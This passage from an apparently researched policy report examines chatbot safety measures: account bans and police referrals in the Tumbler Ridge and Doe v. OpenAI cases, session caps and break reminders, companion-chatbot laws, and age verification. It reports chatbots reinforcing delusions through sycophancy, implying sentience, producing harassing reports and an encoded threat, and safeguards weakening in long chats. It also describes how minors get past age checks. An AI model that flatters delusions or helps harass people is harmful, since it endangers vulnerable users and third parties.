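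Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police would have had to find grounds to act eight months beforehand, based on conversations that the public has largely not seen. Looser criteria for referral will also send the police to more people who were never going to hurt anybody. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, seeking damages and an order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence.

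### Doe v. OpenAI

In the second case, OpenAI banned a man and then restored his access. A plaintiff using the name Jane Doe sued the company in San Francisco on April 9, 2026. Her *Complaint* (2026) gives only her side, and she had not seen the man's chat logs when her lawyer filed it. She relied on documents he had sent her, his descriptions of his chats, and emails to OpenAI that he had copied to her.

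The man was Doe's former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur. She alleges that GPT-4o convinced him that he had found a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. After she ended the relationship, he used ChatGPT to write dozens of reports about her styled as clinical assessments. One gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and her 26%. She says he sent such reports to her family, friends and business contacts.

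According to the *Complaint*, OpenAI deactivated his account on August 28, 2025, for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. He appealed, and later that day the company upheld its decision and said it would consider no further appeals. The next day it apologised, wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account, and restored his access. He then complained to the safety team that his paid subscription was still missing, and linked to one of the reports on Doe. In another message he claimed to be writing 215 scientific papers, so fast that he had no time to read them. Doe alleges that OpenAI treated all this as a login problem.

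On November 13, Doe herself wrote to OpenAI. She identified the man as her stalker, described the reports and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI replied that her message was "extremely serious and troubling", but she says she heard nothing more. She alleges that at the end of December he used ChatGPT to encode a death threat and sent it to her and members of her family. The police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility. On April 8 it ordered his release because the state had not moved him there in time.

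Doe's strongest charge is that OpenAI restored the account despite obvious warnings, but what the reviewer could have seen is unclear. The *Complaint* states that the account already contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". Yet the screenshot showing those titles dates from about September 25, four weeks after the review. The second title may also be less sinister than it sounds. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh guesses that it refers to the man's theory that sleep apnea in mothers suffocates fetuses.

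The weapons flag might have been a false positive. The man wrote constantly about breathing and suffocation, which a classifier could plausibly mistake for an interest in chemical weapons. If so, a reviewer who found no weapon would have been right to restore the account. But the reviewer would have checked only for weapons, and might never have considered whether the man was a danger to someone in particular. Doe raised that question directly in her November message. If what she says is accurate, failing to follow up on it is harder to excuse than restoring the account.

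Besides a suspension, Doe's *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), a request for an emergency court order, asked that OpenAI make sure the man had no new accounts, tell Doe if he tried to use ChatGPT, warn other potential victims and the police if it had reason to believe he was a threat, and hand over his chat logs. On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on May 6 and to give Doe's lawyers the logs by April 17. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had already suspended the account on April 8, when it first learned of the situation. That seems to conflict with Doe's email in November, unless "the situation" meant the man's release. The outcome of the May hearing does not appear to have been reported.

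OpenAI objected that the order might violate the man's right to free speech, citing *Packingham v. North Carolina*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that barred registered sex offenders from social media. People use ChatGPT to look things up as well as to plan harm, so a ban on all use may be far too broad. The man was not a party to the case and could not defend himself. The Volokh Conspiracy takes the objection seriously but applies it only to court orders, since OpenAI is free to close an account on its own. Volokh also accepts that an emergency order may be justified when a court has found that someone committed a crime and is seriously ill. In this case, the criminal court had found the man unfit for trial, and no court had convicted him.

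### What bans and warnings did on social networks

Social networks have banned people for much longer than chatbot companies have, and researchers can measure the results because the posts are public. In 2015 Reddit closed several forums for harassment, including one that mocked fat people and one devoted to racism against Black people. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) used more than 100 million posts and comments to compare members of those two forums with similar users elsewhere on the site, and tracked hateful words typical of the two forums. More of the members than expected stopped using their accounts. Those who stayed cut their use of the hateful words by at least 80%, and the other forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful.

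This is good evidence that the closures worked for Reddit, but Reddit closed the places where members encouraged each other and let most of the members keep their accounts. In a chatbot conversation the encouragement comes from the model, so the nearest equivalent may be to withdraw the model or persona that encouraged the user. The Reddit result is weaker evidence about the effect of banning the user.

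A warning is milder, and on Twitter it had a smaller effect. For *Short of Suspension* (2021), Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues found about 4,300 users who had posted hateful language and followed an account that Twitter had just suspended. They randomly assigned them to receive one of several warnings or none. The researchers sent the warnings from their own small accounts, telling users that they could be suspended too. In the following week, a warning reduced the share of a user's tweets that contained hateful language by up to 10%, and perhaps by 15–20% if its wording made the sender seem legitimate. A month later the effect had faded.

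The researchers assigned the warnings at random, so the evidence for a short-term effect is fairly strong. The effect might extend to a chatbot user who is testing what the company will tolerate. A warning from the company could be more credible than one from a stranger, though the user wouldn't have the example of a suspended acquaintance. But a warning is unlikely to deter someone in a delusional spiral, who doesn't think the conversation breaks any rules. The entrepreneur in Doe's case reportedly took his suspension as a false accusation, and a warning might have confirmed his belief that someone was trying to silence him.

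Neither study measured harm to anybody outside the network. Hateful posts do harm partly because people read them, so removing them from a site removes some of the harm. A private chat has no audience, so the harm comes from what the user believes or does afterwards. Once a company closes the account, it can no longer see even the conversation.

### Where banned users go

In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021) followed two communities that left Reddit for their own websites, one of Donald Trump supporters and one of men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. Both became less active after the move and attracted fewer newcomers, but the Trump supporters who moved showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation than before.

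A suspended chatbot user can move to another service more easily than someone banned from an online community, since there are no other members to bring along. Any other service will start a conversation at once, which can make things better or worse depending on the service. In the replay test by Nicholls and colleagues, some models went along with the invented user's delusion and others resisted it. A new service also starts without the old chat history, and a second chatbot helped Allan Brooks out of his spiral. But a determined user can paste the history back in, as one of the 19 people in Moore and colleagues' logs did to preserve a companion's personality.

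People can also download a model and run it on their own computers. The developer then has no account to suspend and no conversations to review, and users with some technical skill can retrain the model to refuse less. Downloading takes more effort than opening a second account, so a ban may still stop people who act on impulse. It is least likely to stop patient planners, who may also be the most dangerous. No one knows how many banned users switch to another service or a downloaded model.

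### Costs to users, third parties and privacy

A ban may only inconvenience an innocent user, or it may cut off paid work, saved projects or a companion of several years. The user may have no idea which message caused it. A police referral is worse, because an appeal to the company can't undo a visit from armed officers. This is one reason to require much stronger evidence for a referral than for a ban. But in Tumbler Ridge, not making a referral may have harmed people who had never used the account.

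Potential victims may depend on the company to tell them they are in danger. Doe asked OpenAI to warn everyone identified as a target in the man's logs. Warning them could save a life, but it would also mean revealing a user's private conversations based on the company's own reading of them, and the people warned might panic over a fantasy. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argued, in a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn.

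Everyone else loses some privacy, because a company has to scan all conversations to find the few dangerous ones, and human reviewers read some of what it scans. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action by two users, who allege that outside companies review millions of conversations without consent. OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access and work under confidentiality rules. If users stop believing that, some of the people who would benefit most from a gentle response may stop mentioning their worst thoughts, leaving the classifier unable to flag them.

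Outsiders also find it hard to check whether a company strikes the right balance. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI about its policies and its chatbot's interactions with the attacker. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the company did not comply and went to court in October to challenge an order to produce the documents. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that only people who profit from the technology examine these safety systems. Marple wants the law to require companies to report violent threats. Such a law would give executives less discretion, but it could also push companies to report every doubtful case, leaving the police to sort out the false positives.

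## Limiting messages and making people take breaks

A company can limit messages or time with a simple counter, applied to all users or only to those below a certain age, without making the judgement about an individual user that a suspension requires. Limits are cheap, and nobody has to read a private conversation to enforce them. But the same limit that interrupts a delusional spiral also interrupts someone spending a long evening fixing a computer program.

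### Four tools and the causes they could remove

A *session cap* ends a conversation after a set number of turns, so the user has to start a new one. A *daily cap* limits a user's messages or hours per day. A *dismissible reminder* is a suggestion to take a break, which the user can ignore. An *enforced pause* locks the user out for a fixed time.

A long conversation can do harm because of the text that has built up in it, the number of hours it takes, or because the user is tired or has lost track of time. No single tool deals with all four causes.

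| Tool | What it could remove | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Session cap | Accumulated context, if the software clears the history | Total exposure, since the user can start again at once |
| Daily cap | Part of the total exposure, and some tiredness | The context, if the same conversation resumes the next day |
| Dismissible reminder | Losing track of time | Everything else, unless the user decides to stop |
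| Enforced pause | Losing track of time, and tiredness if the pause is long enough | The context, if the same conversation resumes |

The best argument for a session cap is that long histories can make models behave worse, as Moore and colleagues found when users expressed suicidal thoughts. A pause may help the user think more clearly, but it doesn't fix this problem, because if they reopen the same conversation, the software sends the model the same text as before.

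Clearing the history can also backfire. In the replay test by Nicholls and colleagues, the safer models intervened more as the history grew, so a session cap would remove the context that prompted them to intervene. The user still remembers the conversation, and someone who believes they have overturned physics can summarize it for a new chat in one message.

Allan Brooks spent 300 hours with ChatGPT in about three weeks, or roughly 14 hours a day. A reminder every three hours would have reached him about 100 times at most, and he could have dismissed every one. A cap of two hours a day would have cut the total to about 42 hours. Character.AI set that cap for users under 18 while it phased out their open-ended chats, according to Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026).

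### Bing's five-turn limit

Microsoft tried both kinds of cap in February 2023, when it was testing a chatbot inside its search engine, Bing. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of testing, reported that people liked most of the answers, but that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies in a tone the company had not intended. Microsoft suggested this happened because very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes mirrored the tone of the user's messages.

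Microsoft soon limited everyone in the test to 5 turns per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, the software prompted the user to start a new topic and cleared the context so that "the model won't get confused", as Microsoft put it. Microsoft described a fault in the model but dealt with it by restricting users. This was a reasonable stopgap, since a company can add a counter much faster than it can retrain a model. Still, a user asking sensible questions about a holiday had to start again after the fifth, despite having done nothing to cause the problem.

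The daily cap is harder to justify on the same grounds. If clearing the context after five turns prevents the confusion, the eleventh short session of the day should be as safe as the first. Microsoft gave no separate reason for the limit of 50. It said that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But five turns is ten messages, so the 1% figure greatly understates how many conversations the five-turn cap could interrupt.

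Five days later, Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions*. Neowin's *Microsoft expands new Bing chat limits, with major improvements coming Thursday* reported that the company intended to bring back longer chats and had begun testing a setting that let users choose a more precise or more creative tone. On March 8 the limits rose to 10 and 120. Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023) quotes Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi crediting engineers' "steady progress with quality of experience". Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* describes a later increase, which brought sessions back to the length at which Microsoft had first noticed trouble.

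Microsoft therefore relaxed the restriction on users as it improved the product. The company's announcements don't compare the number of bad replies before and after the caps, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the improvement came from shorter chats.

### Break reminders in ChatGPT and Claude

The break reminder that OpenAI added to ChatGPT on August 4, 2025, is much gentler. The pop-up has buttons marked "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI said it would keep adjusting the timing and form so that reminders "feel natural and helpful", but did not say how long a session has to be before one appears.

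That aim may conflict with the reminder's purpose, because the least annoying pop-up may also be the easiest to ignore. Clicks on "This was helpful" would show whether people liked the message, but not whether they stopped chatting. To measure that, OpenAI could show the reminder to a random half of eligible users and compare how long each group kept chatting, how late at night they stopped and how they felt a month later. OpenAI does not appear to have published any measure of the reminder's effect.

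Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, trace the idea to research that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began in the autumn of 2024. The researchers analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people recruited to use it daily for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes.

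OpenAI's safety researchers told the reporters that the study had led to the idea of encouraging people in very long sessions to take a break. But they were unsure how hard to press the product team, and three employees said that some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI didn't act on the suggestion until reports emerged of serious harm to some users. The findings appeared online in March 2025, more than four months before the first break reminder.

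The doubters had a point, because unhappiness may lead people to use a chatbot heavily as well as result from heavy use. That would be a good objection to a strict daily cap, but not to a pop-up that users can dismiss in a second. Testing the pop-up on randomly chosen users would have provided the rigorous evidence that the study lacked.

Anthropic lets users choose whether to set break reminders and quiet hours in Claude, and Engadget's *How to use Claude's Reflect dashboard* explains how to do it. Quiet hours suit people who know they stay up too late and want to decide in advance when to stop. The feature will probably do little for someone in a delusional spiral, who is unlikely to look for it.

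### What the law requires

Several governments now require reminders. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) applies to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must issue a notice at least every three hours during a continuing interaction, reminding the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

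New York's law covers adults too, but the notice it requires need not mention a break. Under New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), operators of AI companions must tell every user that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must give this notice at the start of an interaction, though they need not do so more than once a day, and then at least every three hours if the interaction continues.

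Other states have copied one approach or the other. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island require reminders every three hours for all users, while Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require them only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require them every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* notes that Oregon's message for minors must suggest a break, while Washington's need not. The Oregon and Washington laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

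China's rules for emotional companion services, which came into force on July 15, 2026, set a shorter interval. Anyone who uses a service continuously must get a usage-time reminder every two hours, according to the full text, which City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates into Japanese. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists this reminder among the duties toward users who show signs of dependence, but the full text states it separately. The rules also require a mode for minors with optional time limits, but don't specify a number of hours. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and must not try to keep the conversation going.

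These laws have gaps that will let determined or habitual users keep chatting. The California statute doesn't define a "continuing" interaction, so it is unclear whether the time count starts over after a ten-minute pause. It doesn't require a break reminder for a teenager who chats for two hours and fifty minutes every evening. It is also unclear which general assistants are covered. California exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, which doesn't clearly exempt ChatGPT, while China exempts work assistants and question-answering tools that involve no sustained emotional interaction. Brooks' conversation began as a question about pi and would have been hard to classify under either rule. Neither California nor New York requires the chatbot to stop after the reminder.

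### Evidence from games and gambling

Evidence about stricter limits comes mainly from other industries. In 2019, China restricted players under 18 to 1.5 hours of online games a day, or 3 hours on holidays. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, published in 2023, tested whether heavy play fell afterwards. It used more than 7 billion hours of playtime from over 2.4 billion Chinese player profiles, covering August 2019 to January 2020. It counted play as heavy if it exceeded four hours a day on at least six days a week, according to PocketGamer.biz's *China's game restrictions aren't working*.

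Heavy play didn't fall. Games Globally's *Gaming Mandates*, a summary of the same project, gives the share of heavy players as 0.77% before the limits and 0.88% after. The odds of heavy play rose by a factor of 1.14, well below the factor of 2 that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as practically meaningful. The result held when they also analysed China's 2021 adjustments to the limits.

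The dataset is enormous, but it doesn't settle whether limits work for children, because the limits applied to minors while the analysis covered Chinese player profiles in general. If minors made up one in five heavy players and all of them had obeyed, the share of heavy players would have fallen from 0.77% to about 0.62%, still far from the halving that would have counted as meaningful. A child who cut down from three hours a day to one and a half would not have affected the share, because neither amount is heavy play by this definition. The study is good evidence that the limits did not greatly reduce heavy gaming, at least in the part of the market it covered, but it doesn't show whether some children played less.

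Minors can also get around these limits. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) reports that young users of Chinese companion apps can register with an adult's identity or phone number, even though China's national identity system makes age checks easier there than in the United States.

Research on gambling comes closer to testing an enforced pause. The Norwegian operator Norsk Tipping locked players out for 90 seconds after an hour of continuous play and showed them a pop-up saying how long they had been playing. In *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned players to breaks of 90 seconds, 5 minutes or 15 minutes, with or without a message about how much money they had recently won or lost. Another group kept the existing system. The experiment had 21,129 participants,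 according to *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, a separate study of British casino players.

*Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* reports that players who had to wait 15 minutes then chose to stay away disproportionately longer than those who had to wait 90 seconds or 5 minutes. Random assignment makes this finding fairly strong. But even the comparison group had a 90-second break, so the experiment doesn't show whether a short break is better than none.

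An earlier study gives some reason to doubt that short breaks work. It followed 7,190 people who played Norwegian gambling machines, which also stopped for 90 seconds after an hour. The break had no significant effect on how much they staked or how long they played in their next session, and those who had been interrupted spent more over the following 24 hours. However, the researchers compared them with similar people who had stopped just short of an hour. People who play until a machine stops them may already be keener gamblers, which could explain the extra spending.

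The Norwegian results suggest that a chatbot company that wants a pause to change behaviour should try 15 minutes first, rather than 90 seconds. They don't show that a pause would weaken a false belief. A gambler can't lose money on a locked machine, but a person in a delusional spiral can spend the 15 minutes writing down their theory. A chatbot's next reply also depends on what was said before the break, unlike a gambler's next game, so an experiment should test pauses both with the chat history cleared and with it intact.

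### Reminding a lonely person that the chatbot is not human

Many of the new laws require a reminder that the chatbot isn't human, sometimes with a suggestion to take a break. The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that these reminders could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* explains their reasoning. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots already know they aren't talking to a human and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and they don't expect it to judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. The reminder may therefore draw attention to what attracts them.

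Reminding people every three hours that no person is there may also make them lonelier if a chatbot is their only source of comfort. The researchers fear that in extreme cases the reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts, if users come to believe they can only be with the chatbot by leaving this reality. They don't oppose all reminders, and they suggest that the risk is lower in less emotional conversations. They call for research on when to send reminders.

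This argument is plausible but has little direct evidence, since nobody seems to have randomly assigned lonely users to see the notices or not. The laws rest on the opposite assumption, which is also plausible and has just as little direct evidence. The wording of the notices may matter as much as their timing. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, the chatbots often implied that they were sentient. A user who believes this can agree that the chatbot isn't human without changing any of their other beliefs about it.

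A notice that the chatbot tends to agree with its users would be more relevant to a delusional spiral than a reminder that it isn't real. In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, knowing about sycophancy protected users considerably, though not completely. The notice would also spare lonely people that reminder about their companion, but nobody knows whether people would still read the notice the tenth time they saw it.

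### Long tasks and sudden endings

Limits most often hurt people with a legitimate reason to talk for a long time. A programmer who reaches a session cap has to explain the project again to a model that no longer has access to the earlier conversation. Limits on hours are hardest on people who read or type slowly, and limits on turns are hardest on people who write many short messages.

In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested smaller obstacles. They had 24 people do short writing tasks with an ordinary chatbot and with six versions that they had deliberately made awkward. One showed each reply for only 15 seconds at a time, and another rejected prompts of fewer than 20 words. All six increased the participants' workload and the time they took, but they also made people feel more strongly that the writing was their own.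 Chen and Gero decided against making users wait a long time for each reply, partly because it might feel like a punishment. Their experiment tested involvement in writing rather than protection from harm, and it is too small to settle much about either.

The end of a conversation can be painful for someone who is attached to a chatbot. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI that sought a relationship with its users raised their reported sadness at the end of conversations by about 6 percentage points. Those endings were not forced, and forced ones might well feel worse. So when a limit distresses a user, the company may have helped to cause that distress through the way it designed the chatbot. Permanent endings are the extreme case. When China's two largest AI apps shut down user-made personas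 in July 2026, with about ten days' notice, Just Security found users mourning characters modelled on dead relatives and partners.

A cap is most dangerous when it takes effect just after someone has mentioned suicide. This can happen because the cap depends on how many messages the person has sent, not on what they wrote. Keeping the chat open has risks too, since safeguards can weaken in long conversations. A company could exempt people in crisis, but it would need a classifier to recognise them, and the classifier would miss some. Even without a classifier, the company could warn everybody several turns before the limit and show a crisis line on the closing screen. It could at least show users how long they will have to wait, as Norsk Tipping's pop-up did for gamblers.

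## Checking age and excluding minors

A two-hour cap for teenagers or an hourly reminder for minors works only if the company knows which users are minors. It can ask people how old they are, estimate their age or demand proof. Each method makes different mistakes, and the more reliable ones usually need more personal data.

### Four ways to check an age

The simplest method is to ask for a date of birth at sign-up. This collects little data, but a child can defeat it by typing an earlier year. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, looked at eight large services, including YouTube, TikTok and Discord, and found that in the first half of 2024 many of them asked new users only to declare their age, so a child under 13 could open an account fairly easily (Medianet, 2025). The method's error rate depends on how many children lie. When eSafety later surveyed 357 children who still had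 social media accounts despite a ban on under-16s, 37.1% said an account listed them as 16 or older.

A company can also predict age from behaviour. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part E* lists possible clues, such as a person's school year, transaction history, email metadata and patterns of device use. The user doesn't have to do anything, so there is no single step to cheat on. However, a teenager who borrows a parent's account may pass as an adult. The company also has to analyse every user's habits, and outsiders can't check the predictions' accuracy without access to the same private data.

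Facial age estimation software takes a selfie and uses a trained model to analyse features such as skin texture and bone structure. It then reports an estimated age, or only whether the person is above the limit, and deletes the image. Some systems do all this on the user's phone. Children can try to pass the check by wearing make-up, using an older friend's face or making repeated attempts.

An identity document states the date of birth, so the checker doesn't have to estimate age. The checker may also compare the photo with a live selfie, which makes a borrowed passport harder to use. Errors come from forged or borrowed documents and from adults who have no suitable document. It is unclear how often children get past a check with a forged or borrowed document. In the eSafety survey, 12% of the children with accounts had got around a check by "another method", but that answer covered both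 make-up tricks and other people's IDs.

### Face estimates near the age limit

Error rates are better documented for face estimation than for other methods, partly because the Australian government funded a large trial before its social media ban. The table, based on the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), shows how often systems from six providers judged people of different ages to be at least 16.

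| Actual age | Should pass? | Share judged 16 or older |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | No | 25.2% |
| 13 | No | 38.3% |
| 14 | No | 59.4% |
| 15 | No | 73.3% |
| 16 | Yes | 86.1% |
| 17 | Yes | 91.3% |
| 18 | Yes | 97.6% |
| 19 | Yes | 93.7% |
| 20 | Yes | 96.0% |
| 21 and over | Yes | 98.6% |

Nearly three in four 15-year-olds passed. If the errors had been equally likely in both directions, fewer than half would have passed, so the systems tended to overestimate these teenagers' ages. The table also leaves out two providers that did consistently badly at this limit. The best systems in the trial had an average error of 1.3 to 1.5 years, but the average error for 15-year-olds across the six providers was 3.0 years.

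The Age Check Certification Scheme still concluded that age estimation can work if services don't rely on it to enforce an exact age. It proposes a *buffer* around the age limit. A service for adults might accept anyone who looks at least 21, refuse anyone who looks under 15, and send everyone in between to a second check, such as an identity document. A wider buffer lets fewer minors through but means more young adults have to show documents. It may also burden women and people who aren't white more than others, because some systems were less accurate for them near the limit.

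The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests a very wide buffer in its "Challenge 25" test, which measures how often software mistakes someone under age for 25 or older. In the first round, in 2024, the error rate on one set of photos ranged from 4.7% to 35.3%, according to Biometric Update. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the best system had reached 1.7% by May 2026. NIST (2026) says these photos were taken at immigration office interviews, usually against a plain white background and without glasses. Selfies taken in a dark bedroom may well produce more errors. If a chatbot company set the bar at 25, most of its users aged 18 to 24 would need a second check.

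Companies can also undo the benefit of a good test by letting people retake it. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) found that some platforms had let under-16s repeat the same check until they passed. If a 13-year-old had a 38% chance of passing each time and the attempts were independent, the chance of passing at least once in three attempts would be 1 − 0.62³, or about 76%. The real figure is probably lower, because the same face tends to get similar estimates, but better lighting or a different expression could still help the child pass.

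### Changing the replies for teenagers

Once a company has decided that a user is probably a minor, it can shut them out or give them a teen version of the chatbot that behaves differently. The teen version is a change to the model, but it still depends on a check of the user's age, which can be wrong. A minor who passes as an adult gets the adult chatbot under either approach. An adult mistaken for a minor loses the whole service if minors are shut out, but only some kinds of reply if minors get a teen version. A company can therefore more easily justify treating doubtful cases as minors when it offers a teen version.

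OpenAI uses age prediction to decide which users get a teen version of ChatGPT. It announced the plan in September 2025, weeks after it was sued by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. The rollout began in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system considers the user's stated age, the age of the account, the times of day the person is active and how they use the service over time. If OpenAI is unsure or lacks information, it defaults to the teen version. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds that the system may look at the general topics a person talks about. The prediction can override the birth date given at sign-up, and it can change later, so an adult may be moved to the teen version after months in the ordinary one.

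An adult who is moved by mistake receives an email and a prompt in ChatGPT, and can then appeal in four steps:

1. The user chooses "Verify age" in the account settings.
2. Persona, an outside company, asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country.
3. Persona tells OpenAI the person's date of birth or estimated age, but does not pass on the photo or document.
4. If the person is an adult, OpenAI removes the teen restrictions and stops predicting their age. Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days.

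Users who don't want to prove their age can keep using the teen version. That makes the appeal less coercive than one where adults must show their face or a passport to get back in. But if the selfie check estimates age from the face, it will be least reliable for people close to 18. Some 17-year-olds will probably pass, and some 19-year-olds will have to show an ID.

OpenAI acknowledges that age prediction "is not perfect", but does not appear to have published an error rate. Even a 2% error rate among adults would misclassify two million of every 100 million as minors. Successful appeals wouldn't reveal the true rate, because some adults won't notice that they are being treated as minors or won't bother to appeal. Appeals also wouldn't reveal how many minors the system misses, since a teenager has little reason to report being treated as an adult.

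OpenAI launched its current teen version, ChatGPT for Teens, on August 18, 2026. Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*, reported that the company would try to enrol all young users automatically. The teen version reduces graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay, dangerous viral challenges and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. Limiting romantic roleplay may help prevent emotional reliance, but none of these restrictions would stop a chatbot from falsely telling a teenager that they had discovered a new branch of mathematics.

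The teen version also has to protect the teenagers who end up in it. Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's media group Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rates ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The chatbot refused explicit sexual roleplay, but other protections failed, and some got worse in the new version. The testers also explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent's, and the parents' accounts received no alerts. The missing alerts are plainly a failure, whereas the overall rating depends on how much risk the institute considers acceptable.

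### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI took the other approach, announcing on October 29, 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by November 25, with a daily cap until then. It replaced the chats with "Stories", interactive fiction in which the user picks characters and a genre and makes choices as the plot unfolds. Minors could keep their accounts and the characters, but not the free-form conversation in which an intimate relationship can develop.

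Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) describes claims that the company's products contributed to several teenagers' suicides and encouraged others toward violence against their families. The company responded by removing the feature at the centre of those claims for minors, which it could do without first making the chatbot safe for them. But adults kept the same kind of chat, as did any minor the age check missed.

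There seem to be no public figures on what the excluded users did next. Some may have switched to Stories or spent more time with friends, while others may have given a false age or moved to another companion app. Character.AI couldn't tell these outcomes apart from its own activity data alone, because a teenager who left for a riskier app would look the same there as one who gave up chatbots. The company could have surveyed a sample of young users before the change and contacted them again a few months later.

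Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, nearly a year after it excluded minors. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, writes that anyone who had followed the company for a while would not have been surprised. The company also faced lawsuits over the deaths of young users, which could have damaged its finances whether or not it had excluded minors. The timing of the bankruptcy therefore doesn't show that a companion company needs teenagers to survive.

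In December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says the service will keep running and the buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or data. That does not settle whether the new owner will continue to keep minors out of open-ended chat. A company can reverse a voluntary policy, which is one reason Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the law to impose a duty of care.

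### Laws and bills on age checks

Many laws give minors extra protection without requiring a company to find out which users are minors. California's companion chatbot law, for example, requires break reminders for users the operator *knows* are minors. A company that never checks therefore has fewer duties than one that does, which may discourage careless companies from checking.

Some bills would go much further. The GUARD Act, which US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would require chatbot companies to verify users' ages and would bar minors from AI companions. That same month, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have kept children from using any companion chatbot that could foreseeably cause harm, such as by encouraging suicide. Newsom supported the bill's aim but worried that its broad restrictions might amount to a total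 ban for minors.

US state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to Ambrose (2026) in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that many of the bills copy measures that have proved ineffective on social media, including age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms. Australia has tried a national social media ban, so the claim that such measures are ineffective can now be partly tested.

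### Australia's under-16 rule

Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent people under 16 from having accounts. The rule covers ten services that eSafety assessed, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. It can show whether an age gate keeps children out, but because it doesn't cover chatbots, it can't show whether keeping children away from a chatbot makes them safer.

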